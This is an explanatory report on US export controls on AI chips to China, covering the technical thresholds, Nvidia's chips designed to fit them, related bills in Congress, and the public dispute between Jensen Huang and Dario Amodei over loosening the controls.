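# The disagreement in Silicon Valley over semiconductor export controls

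## What do the chip export controls restrict?

An export control bars companies from sending a product to certain countries or buyers, either entirely or without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to AI chips, which are processors built for training and running artificial intelligence models, and to many of the machines that make those chips. China is the main target, and the aim is to limit its compute, meaning the computing power available there for training and running these models.

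The export controls set technical limits on particular products, and the government has changed those limits several times. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, argues that heavy controls give Chinese rivals a large market and its developers. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues that the United States should withhold advanced chips as it would nuclear weapons or materials.

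The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), or BIS, which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued the first set. It cited China's rapid work on exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations a second, and China's announced plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the follow-up rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS added that AI models can help improve weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. It also wrote that it had tried not to undercut American technological leadership or "unduly interfere with commercial trade". Those aims are in tension with the security goals, and the two camps in Silicon Valley disagree about how to reconcile them.

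### One chip's route to a data centre

Nvidia's H100 chip, launched in 2022, passes through several countries before anyone uses it. Nvidia's engineers design it with electronic design automation (EDA) software, most of which comes from American suppliers such as Cadence and Synopsys. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for other firms. TSMC prints the circuit patterns layer by layer onto discs of silicon.

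TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to print the finest layers of a chip. EUV machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Chinese chipmakers widely use an older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which in its most advanced form uses a wavelength of 193 nanometres. After making the processor, TSMC mounts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which come from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A fast processor sits idle if its memory delivers data too slowly. Server builders typically fit eight finished chips into each machine, and a data centre links thousands of them.

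The US government can restrict China's access to advanced chips at several points in the supply chain. It can block sales of chipmaking machines to Chinese factories, or persuade the Dutch and Japanese governments to do so. It can also block sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which Chinese designers would otherwise pair with their own processors, and stop Nvidia from shipping finished chips to China. Finally, it can restrict remote access, in which Chinese users run work over a network on chips in data centres outside China.

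The export controls left remote access unrestricted the longest. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Until November 2026, the controls therefore did not stop a data centre in a third country from renting time on an H100 to a Chinese company that could not buy one.

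The government has also restricted sales of chip design (EDA) software to China once, as part of a trade dispute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS told EDA suppliers in May 2025 that they needed licences for sales to China. BIS dropped the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare-earth magnets to American firms.

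These refusals are effective because few countries can make the technology involved. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the United States and a small number of democratic allies as the only producers of advanced chips and of many key inputs. This is no longer quite true, because the Chinese electronics company Huawei now has its own line of AI chips, Ascend. But the concentration of production shaped the policy. Using chips as its example, the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) argued that innovating faster than China and staying a generation or two ahead would fail on its own, and that the United States also had to deny and delay China's access to critical technology.

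### How BIS refuses a sale

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Each entry has a code, a technical description and a set of destinations for which an exporter needs a licence. AI chips come under code 3A090. A company that wants to ship one checks whether it needs a licence for the destination and, if so, applies to BIS, which reviews the application with other agencies. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country.

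In practice, the United States restricts only a small percentage of its technology exports to China, according to a shorter brief by the same research staff, also called *U.S. Export Controls and China*. Chinese companies can still buy a lot of equipment for making older kinds of chips.

BIS can still approve exports that require a licence. It publishes the policy under which it will review applications, and that policy often matters more than the requirement. Under the 2023 rule, AI chips bound for China faced a presumption of denial, while those bound for most other countries where BIS required a licence faced a presumption of approval. A third policy, case-by-case review, carries no presumption either way. BIS has wide discretion in deciding applications. The Congressional Research Service reports that between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS licensed exports worth over $100 billion to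 Huawei and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, while both companies were under special restrictions.

The chip rules also apply to buyers outside China if their headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. Exporters had become unsure how far this rule reached, so BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the question, according to Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Under that guidance, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, just as it would to send them to the parent in Shenzhen.

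The restrictions on Huawei and SMIC came through the Entity List, a register of companies, institutes and people whom BIS considers a risk to US national security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with controlled goods and many uncontrolled ones. BIS can add a name quickly, without rewriting any technical limit, but names are easy to change. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a Chinese government consortium and reportedly moved some research teams and technology with it. BIS did not list Honor, which went back to licensing American technology. The Congressional Research Service found that, as of September 2025, ChangXin Memory Technologies, the firm leading China's effort to make HBM, was also not on the list and could buy American chipmaking equipment.

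The foreign direct product rule can extend US export controls to chips that never enter the United States, such as one that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer. BIS applies the controls to a foreign-made item if the maker produced it directly with specified American technology or software, or in a plant that depends on specified American equipment. Virtually every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule lets Washington restrict sales between two foreign companies.

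BIS used the rule against Huawei in 2020 and extended it to advanced computing and supercomputers in October 2022. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking machines, with exemptions for countries whose own controls match American policy. In October 2023, BIS added two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List. Together, the listing and the rule meant that any foundry making chips for them, in any country, needed a BIS licence before delivering the chips, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* by the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

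Companies that break the rules face prosecution. In July 2025 Cadence pleaded guilty to selling EDA tools to China's National University of Defense Technology and agreed to pay over $140 million. BIS had listed the university in 2015 for its work on supercomputers with nuclear uses. Liability generally depends on what an exporter knew about the end use of its product, so a seller faces less legal risk when a buyer conceals the real customer.

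### The speed limit, and the chips Nvidia built to fit it

For AI chips the central measure is total processing performance, or TPP. AI models run mostly on one small step of arithmetic, the multiply-accumulate: multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. Bureau of Industry and Security rules count this as two operations, following industry habit, and define

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulates per second) × (bit length of the numbers).

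The first two terms give the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, the figure that manufacturers advertise. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input to the multiplication. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so whether a chip exceeded a limit on raw speed could depend on which format the manufacturer quoted. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that difference. BIS set the limit at 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion with 16-bit numbers. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts.

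The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit. Nvidia also advertises a speed of about 1,979 trillion, which applies when the chip can skip zeros in a suitably sparse table of numbers, but BIS counts only dense calculation, with no skipping. Nvidia's older A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit.

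The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it met a threshold for processing speed and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The data rate matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a slow link leaves the chips idle. Nvidia easily avoided the restriction by cutting the link speed on its chips for China to 400 gigabytes a second and selling them as the A800 and the H800. The H800 was as fast as the H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek used it for its language model.

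BIS closed the gap a year later, in October 2023, with a rule that dropped link speed as a test and kept the old performance limit, according to the National Law Review. The rule caught the H800, whose TPP of 15,824 had always exceeded that limit. BIS also added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. This was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a large forbidden one, according to Wiley's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*. A limit on TPP alone would allow four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each, which together have a higher TPP than an H100.

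For chips that companies design or market for data centres, the 2023 limits come to this:

- at a TPP of 4,800 or more, the control applies whatever the density;
- from 2,400 up to 4,800, it applies at a density of 1.6 or more;
- from 1,600 up to 2,400, it applies at a density of 3.2 or more.

Exporters of the less powerful controlled chips may be able to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security instead of applying for a full licence. Gaming processors and other chips not meant for data centres are controlled only if their total processing performance is 4,800 or more.

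In November 2023 Nvidia announced the H20, a cut-down H100 with far fewer working cores. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. To avoid the control, it then only had to stay below a density of 3.2. The H20 keeps the H100's large die of about 814 square millimetres, though much of it is inactive, so its density is 2,368 divided by 814, or 2.9. At the same speed, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have brought the chip under the control. Nvidia also gave the H20 a fast link again, because BIS no longer counted link speed.

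| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Link (gigabytes per second) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Over | Over |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Over | Over |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | 400 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 900 | Under | Under |

The H20 has 15% of the H100's TPP, but TPP measures arithmetic and leaves out memory. The H20 has more memory than the standard H100 (96 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster (about 4 terabytes a second against 3.35). Arithmetic usually limits the speed of training a model, but memory often limits the speed of running a finished one, which engineers call inference. The H20 is therefore much better at inference than its TPP suggests. BIS later took account of this by setting a ceiling on memory bandwidth alongside the one on TPP in its *Revision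 to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

Nvidia broke no rules. BIS had published exact limits, and a company with customers in China had good reason to design chips just within them. Its American competitor AMD did the same, and ChangXin reportedly recalculated the features of its memory chips to stay under the 2022 limits. With exact limits, exporters know what they can sell, but they also know how to design new products that the rules allow. The alternative is a vaguer standard, and businesses were already complaining to BIS that the 2022 rule was too complex for most of them to follow.

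### Machines, memory and third countries

The first major refusal came in 2019, when the Dutch government, under American pressure, began declining to license exports of ASML's EUV machines to China. According to *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, this should in principle keep Chinese factories from making chips of the two- and three-nanometre generations, the most advanced. Until 2022 Washington's own chip controls mostly targeted individual companies through the Entity List.

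On 7 October 2022, BIS changed its method with a rule that covered the whole of China, whoever the buyer was. It restricted advanced AI chips, parts for Chinese supercomputers, and equipment for factories making advanced chips. BIS put the rule into force without the usual prior comment period, and later explained that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. In a comment submitted afterwards, one member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would fill the gap left by American suppliers. BIS replied that it shared the concern about unilateral controls and meant to keep its own as focused as possible. The constituent's warning predates the H20 and is the core of the case Huang makes now.

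The October 2023 rule restricted the H800. Because BIS had seen that chips could reach China through other countries, the rule also extended the licence requirement to several dozen of them, including much of the Middle East and Central Asia.

On 2 December 2024, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), restricting its sale to anyone in China. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* lists this change first. Until then, Chinese chip designers could buy foreign HBM to use with their own processors. Some experts regard HBM as the main obstacle to mass-producing Huawei's Ascend chips. The same package added 140 companies to the Entity List, restricted more chipmaking tools, and covered South Korean manufacturers through the foreign direct product rule.

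The most ambitious rule, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, lasted four months. BIS announced it in January 2025 under the title *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). It would have divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 close partners could have traded advanced chips without licences. Most other countries would have needed licences, with a cap on the total computing power that each company could send to each country, though data centres that BIS had approved in advance could have imported chips under a general permission. China, Russia and North Korea would have faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it, if the model was not publicly available and had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

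Supporters of the rule could argue that limiting exports to China does little if Chinese companies can obtain or use the same chips in a neighbouring country. Although the dispute was with China, the rule created licensing problems for most of the world, including friendly governments that wanted to build data centres. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. On the same day BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls because, in its view, Huawei had developed them in breach of those controls.

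As of early December 2026, BIS requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to China and presumes that it will refuse licences for the fastest ones. Since January 2026, it has reviewed applications case by case for weaker chips and the H200, a successor to the H100 with more memory. This change came after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 there in exchange for a payment to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines the legal basis for that deal. On 16 November 2026, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, extended the licence requirement to large-scale remote access by Chinese companies.

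## Who in Silicon Valley wants the controls loosened, and who wants them kept?

Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic (Semafor, *Anthropic*, 2026), but the two companies disagreed over the decision to consider H200 sales to China. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision "crazy" and compared it to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

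Advocates of looser controls want American companies to sell more AI chips to China, while supporters of the controls want to keep advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, out of the country. Few technology companies have campaigned openly for either position. The largest buyers of AI chips have said little, and their statements do not always agree.

### Chip sellers and their allies in the White House

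Nvidia's Jensen Huang is the best-known advocate of loosening the controls. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology. He added that America should get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, so he is not asking for unlimited sales. *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported the day before the hearing that he wants Nvidia to be able to compete in China because he thinks restrictions could give Huawei a protected market.

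AMD has the same commercial interest but a lower profile. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, told a Senate hearing in May 2025 that other technologies would fill the gap if the rest of the world could not adopt American ones.

Two technology investors joined the Trump administration in 2025. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended renewed sales of the H20 in July 2025, arguing that Nvidia should compete for part of the Chinese market rather than leave all of it to Huawei. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was more cautious. In May 2025 he wanted American chips to spread through the rest of the world, but said that both political parties still worried about what would happen to the chips inside China.

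Krishnan came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The firm is a main funder of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI regulation. The fund campaigns on how governments should regulate AI models, so the firm's donations do not show whether it wants Nvidia to sell H200s to China.

### Anthropic and the other control advocates

Anthropic has campaigned for chip controls more openly than any other leading model developer. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that supports both AI safeguards and chip controls. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company called for tighter controls and warned that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. Anthropic attributed much of the rivals' progress to unauthorised distillation,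 or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. By December, Amodei held that the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them.

Most of Anthropic's allies on this question are in Washington. FDD Action (2026), a national security lobbying group, published a coalition letter in June asking Congress to strengthen the controls. The conservative organisations American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action later sent House leaders a similar request.

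Politicians do not divide over chip controls the way they do over AI regulation. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who wants "continued American AI dominance", both want strict chip controls. At the December hearing, Warren said that people's views on regulation made no difference on this issue, since she had not met anyone in either party who wanted the Chinese military to have American AI (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

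Companies also treat chip export controls and restrictions on open-weight models as separate questions. In July 2026, Microsoft and Meta joined Nvidia in urging the government not to impose broad restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). Eight months earlier, Microsoft had supported a bill that would have limited Nvidia's exports to China.

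### The interview of 15 April 2026

Huang had talked about AI on many podcasts without having to defend chip sales at length. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* counted more than fifteen appearances of over an hour since the controls began in October 2022, and found that almost none of the hosts had really raised chips or China. The technology analyst Ben Thompson was an exception, but ChinaTalk said he mostly agreed with Huang.

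On 15 April 2026, in the podcast episode *Jensen Huang*, Dwarkesh Patel questioned Huang about China for more than half an hour, making the case for export controls without committing himself to it. He began by saying that he did not know whether selling chips to China was good, and that he liked to play devil's advocate against his guests. When he interviewed Amodei, he had argued the other way, asking why America and China could not both have "a country of geniuses" in a data centre.

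Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview a few days earlier helped Patel's argument. The company had held the model back from public release because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Patel asked whether China could have built such a model first with more chips. Huang replied that China already had enough computing power to train one.

According to ChinaTalk, Patel had the better arguments, and Huang stretched the truth most when describing how many chips Chinese factories can make. But its author is not neutral, having often criticised Huang's position on export controls. The interview is useful mainly because both men had to answer each other's objections, unlike in a prepared statement or a friendly interview.

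### What each company stands to gain or lose

According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia and AMD are the only American companies that gain commercially from AI chip sales to China. The rest of the industry buys chips or competes with the Chinese companies that would use them.

| Companies | What more AI chip sales to China would bring them |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia, AMD | More revenue, and more developers who write software for their chips |
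| Anthropic, OpenAI | Chinese competitors with more compute |
| Microsoft, Amazon | More competition for scarce Nvidia chips, which they rent out to customers |
| Google | Competitors with more compute, though Google can rely on its own AI chips |
| Meta | More competition for chips, and stronger Chinese rivals in open-weight models |

Nvidia's potential loss is hard to estimate. Huang told Patel that Nvidia's processors were in short supply, so the company can presumably sell elsewhere some of what it cannot sell in China. But Chinese customers would make it less dependent on a few very large customers. Patel put the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from five big cloud companies at 60%, and some of those companies design their own chips. Huang answered that most of the chips they buy serve outside customers, who prefer Nvidia. He also said that half of the world's AI developers are in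 China. Nvidia wants them to keep using CUDA, its software for programming its chips.

The shortage matters to cloud companies because of how Nvidia handles orders. Huang said Nvidia sets a price, never sells to the highest bidder, and serves customers roughly in the order they buy, provided their data centres are ready. A large Chinese order for the same chips could therefore make an American buyer wait longer, even if that buyer were willing to pay more. Chinese orders for older chips would have less effect, unless those chips used the same scarce memory or factory capacity.

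Model developers have the clearest commercial reason to support the controls. Patel cited Chinese AI leaders who said a lack of compute was holding them back. If they are right, the controls weaken some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's competitors.

Anthropic's relations with its suppliers complicate this. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested up to $10 billion in Anthropic and up to $30 billion in OpenAI, so Nvidia also profits when American model developers do well. But Anthropic runs many of its models on chips designed by Google and Amazon, which invested early and gained a large customer for those chips. Huang said with regret that Nvidia could not have made such an investment at the time. He attributed all the growth in Google's and Amazon's AI chips to Anthropic.

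These other suppliers make it less risky for Anthropic to oppose Nvidia. ChinaTalk was surprised that so few companies publicly supported limits on chip sales, and suggested that some feared Nvidia would retaliate when allocating chips. It gave no example of a company that Nvidia had punished, and Huang's account of how Nvidia handles orders is incompatible with such retaliation.

### The GAIN AI Act

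The fight over the GAIN AI Act in 2025 revealed the cloud companies' interests. The bill would have required chipmakers to supply waiting American buyers before shipping advanced AI chips to China and other countries of concern. Its supporters said that American customers should not have to wait behind China's technology giants. According to Mondaq's summary, they also argued that American researchers and businesses lose the use of every advanced chip sent abroad.

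Senators added the GAIN AI Act to their version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Because Congress passes an NDAA every year, sponsors often attach measures that might not get a vote of their own. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for large technology companies, wrote on 8 September 2025 to oppose the GAIN AI Act (ITI, 2025). It called the bill "overly broad" and warned that it would strain BIS's limited staff and money. Nvidia said it did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill addressed a problem that did not exist.

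CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill also covered older chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls and which CSIS thought posed no threat to national security. Other opponents thought the bill would alienate friendly countries and drive them towards Chinese suppliers. Huang's later remark about a shortage supports part of the case for the bill, but it does not show that American customers were waiting for the particular chips Nvidia wanted to sell to China.

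Some ITI members disagreed with its position. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill and that Amazon's cloud division had privately told Senate staff it did too. Both companies buy large numbers of Nvidia chips, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese buyers. Anthropic also supported it, while Google and Meta had taken no position. Huang lobbied against the bill in person in Washington in early December. Congress left it out of the final defence bill that month, and it never became law.

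### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a response to the Trump administration's decision to allow more chip sales. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the administration upended a years-long bipartisan consensus on restricting China's access to the best AI chips. The bill would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and wait for a review before licensing sales of sensitive chips to adversary nations, a process FDD Action compared to congressional review of foreign arms sales. It would also write the existing restrictions on the most advanced chips into law, so that a president could not lift them alone.

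American Compass said other advanced chips should be sold only if the sales do not help an adversary's military or reduce American supply. The supply condition preserves the central idea of the GAIN AI Act.

In January 2026 Sacks endorsed a social media post that blamed the AI OVERWATCH Act on "Never Trumpers" and former staff of Presidents Obama and Biden. The Republican-majority House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 2. In July, Senator Jim Banks announced that it was part of the Senate's defence bill, and in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) he presented it as a way of reinforcing Trump's own policy. But Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the Act and two related bills, although it had given senators technical help with the text.

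The Chip Security Act would make companies track their AI chips to counter smuggling, and the MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China. In early September ITI asked Congress to remove both, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, from the defence bill. A spokesperson said the three would "undermine the American tech stack", a term that advocates of looser controls use for American chips, software, cloud services and models used together. The sponsors had already cut the review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act from two years to 18 months, but ITI still called 18 months "an eternity".

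On 8 September, Curi (2026) revealed in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* that Anthropic supports all three bills and left ITI over the letter. ITI described its opposition as the "broad consensus position" of its members, who include Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have long been members too.

That consensus fits poorly with what some of these companies did in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon had supported the GAIN AI Act. OpenAI had proposed in March 2025 that the government keep China in the most restricted group of countries for AI exports. By August, its chief executive, Sam Altman, was telling reporters his instinct was that chip controls did not work, because China could build its own factories or find other ways around them. OpenAI has therefore shown signs of moving towards those who want the controls loosened. The evidence that Microsoft and Amazon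 have shifted is weaker, since a company can support a rule that puts it ahead of Chinese buyers and still dislike a longer licensing process. It is also hard to tell from a trade association's letter how strongly any one member agrees with it. There is even less evidence of where Google and Meta stand.

At the end of September, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were both lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions.

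They did not get the measures removed. On 8 December congressional negotiators released a compromise defence bill that contained all three. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described Congress as on track to pass the bill within days. It was due to go to the House Rules Committee on 9 December and then to final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). As of that day, the AI OVERWATCH Act was close to passing but was not yet law.

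### The charges of self-interest

At the December hearing, Warren accused Huang of putting national security at risk for years to boost Nvidia's profits. In his written statement for the hearing, Huang said in general terms that national security comes first, the government sets the policy and Nvidia's job is to comply. He had given Patel a more ambitious defence, arguing that Nvidia's interests and the country's largely coincide because it is an American company and its sales abroad strengthen American technology as a whole.

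Huang made the opposite charge in the same interview, saying that giving up the Chinese market would harm the country "all for the benefit of one company". He did not name the company in that sentence, but he and Patel had been discussing Anthropic and its model Mythos. He also asked Patel why one layer of the AI industry should lose a whole market so that another could benefit. Patel replied that AI models concerned him because they could carry out cyberattacks, and that running them took compute.

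Anthropic stopped serving companies under majority Chinese ownership in September 2025, and Amodei said the following month that this had cost it significant revenue. This is some evidence of sincerity, but it is not conclusive, because the policy also makes it harder for Chinese rivals to copy Anthropic's models. The company's public attacks on a major investor's business are also hard to explain as a simple pursuit of money.

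Even if both men cared only about profit, whether their arguments work would still depend on how many chips Huawei can make each year and how much extra compute would help Chinese developers. People with no stake in either company can investigate both questions.

A speaker's motives matter more when listeners have to take his word. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, Huang said "millions" and gave no source. Since a high figure helps his case, it needs independent confirmation. At the December hearing, Huang said he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, as PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported. That statement deserves more trust because he had no commercial reason to invent an admission that hurts him.

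## Why do some say that controls hand the market to China?

Jensen Huang's main argument for selling AI chips in China is about software developers. He thinks that the country whose chips they program for will lead the industry in the long run. He has made the argument in pieces, mostly in interviews. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. China is one of the largest computing markets, and by Huang's count half the world's AI developers work there.
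2. Computing platforms hold on to their users, so an American company that loses China will struggle to win it back.
3. Chinese customers who cannot buy from Nvidia buy from Huawei, and their money pays for Huawei's next chips.
4. Chinese companies give away many of the best open models. If they tune those models for Huawei's chips, buyers in other countries will have a reason to choose Huawei too.
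5. Nvidia loses revenue that would have paid for research, which weakens American technology.

If all five are true, the controls cost the United States its lead in chips and leave China with an AI industry anyway.

Huang's allies in the White House took up different parts of this argument. David Sacks defended sales to China itself, while Sriram Krishnan mainly wanted American chips to spread elsewhere. Krishnan's position is coherent, since American companies can compete with Huawei in India or the Gulf without selling anything in China, but Huang thinks that approach achieves little. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Ben Thompson suggested that the new Gulf deals and the end of the AI Diffusion Rule had got Nvidia halfway to what it wanted. Huang answered that China was about 90% of the problem, because a platform that developed there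 without American competition would later spread abroad.

### The five layers

Huang describes AI as a five-layer cake: energy at the bottom, then chips, data-centre infrastructure, models and, at the top, applications. He told Patel that the United States should win all five layers, and that applications matter most because the societies that use AI most will gain most from it. He therefore complains that export controls sacrifice one layer to protect another.

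It is fair to describe the industry as layers, but the description doesn't help when a gain in one layer causes a loss in another. A chip sold to a Chinese developer adds to Nvidia's sales, but it also helps that developer compete with American models and applications. Patel pressed Huang on a worse case, in which a Chinese lab uses Nvidia hardware to build the first model that can find security flaws on a large scale. Huang agreed that this would not be good. He returned to his principle that the United States should have the newest chips first, which supports limiting what Nvidia sells to China as well as selling there.

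### Who emptied the Chinese market?

In May 2025, Huang estimated that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, and in April 2026 he said that China made up about 40% of the world's technology industry. Patel did not dispute these figures, and his objections do not depend on the market being small.

The count of developers is less reliable. In the same May 2025 interview, Huang said that half the world's AI researchers "are Chinese" and that half of the developers are in the Chinese market. By October he was saying that half the researchers are in China. These claims measure different things. A Chinese researcher at OpenAI counts toward only the first, and Huang himself remarked on how many researchers from China work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He gave no source for any of the claims. China clearly has a great many AI developers, but the evidence is too weak to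 support an argument that relies on the share being exactly half.

Huang's best-known figure comes from October 2025, when he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, as Ma (2025) reported in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*. The figure describes new sales. The chips that Chinese companies had already bought still worked, and six months later Huang told Patel that China's open models were still built on Nvidia's technology. So Nvidia could lose its sales in China without immediately losing the developers who build on its technology.

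Huang blamed American policy, which did cause much of the fall, but by the time he said "0%" the Chinese government was also keeping Nvidia's sales down. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20. In August it began granting licences for certain Nvidia and AMD chips in exchange for 15% of the revenue, but Ma notes that Chinese regulators had by then reportedly told domestic companies not to buy them.

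Critics of loosening the controls say that Beijing will favour Chinese chips whatever Washington does, so Nvidia would lose the market slowly instead of quickly. The timing supports them. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, called for more home-made chips, and Huawei announced its first Ascend processors in 2018, four years before the first controls on the whole country. Huang replies that the controls sped up the process and forced Chinese developers to concentrate on Chinese hardware. Both accounts can be true, because Beijing already wanted companies to switch and the controls gave them a commercial reason to do so.

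In April 2026 the market research firm TrendForce relayed reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei's next-generation chips, and that the demand had pushed Huawei's prices up by around 20%. This is good evidence that the controls divert money from Nvidia to Huawei. The price rise also suggests that Huawei could not produce enough to meet the demand. If so, the controls raise Huawei's profits immediately, but its output can grow only as fast as Chinese factories expand, and the speed of that expansion is disputed.

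Patel saw a contradiction. Huang seemed to be saying both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in an open contest because its chips are far better, and that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That removes the contradiction, but if Huawei's chips are a worse substitute, Chinese developers get less done with them for now, which is what advocates of the controls want. Huang's argument therefore depends on the long run, and on whether customers who have switched will ever switch back.

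### Platforms, phones and telephone networks

Huang said in the Stratechery interview that as more of a computing platform's machines come into use, more developers write programs for them, which makes the machines more useful and increases sales. He told Patel that several hundred million Nvidia processors are in use and that every cloud company offers them. A developer who writes for CUDA can expect the program to run almost anywhere. If it fails, the fault is probably in the developer's own code rather than in Nvidia's software, which saves the developer a lot of time.

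He cites x86 and ARM as platforms that keep their users. Each is a basic set of instructions that processors follow. Intel and AMD processors use x86, and nearly all phones use ARM. A program built for one will not run directly on the other. Both have lasted for decades, but some customers can switch. Apple began moving its Mac computers from x86 to its own ARM chips in 2020. It could do this because it controlled the hardware and the operating system and had the engineers to convert the software.

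Patel made much the same point about AI. He asked why Chinese labs that bought from Nvidia would stay with Nvidia if American labs such as Anthropic can use several kinds of chip. Huang said that switching chips takes a lot of work and called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend". He said the tens of thousands of smaller AI companies will choose whatever is most common and works best from the start.

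Each is right about a different kind of customer. Lock-in is weaker for a company that spends billions on chips than for a start-up with twenty employees, because the larger company can afford a team to write software for a new chip. Patel is right about the large companies, which account for most of the spending and matter most for building the strongest models. In China, they include DeepSeek and Alibaba.

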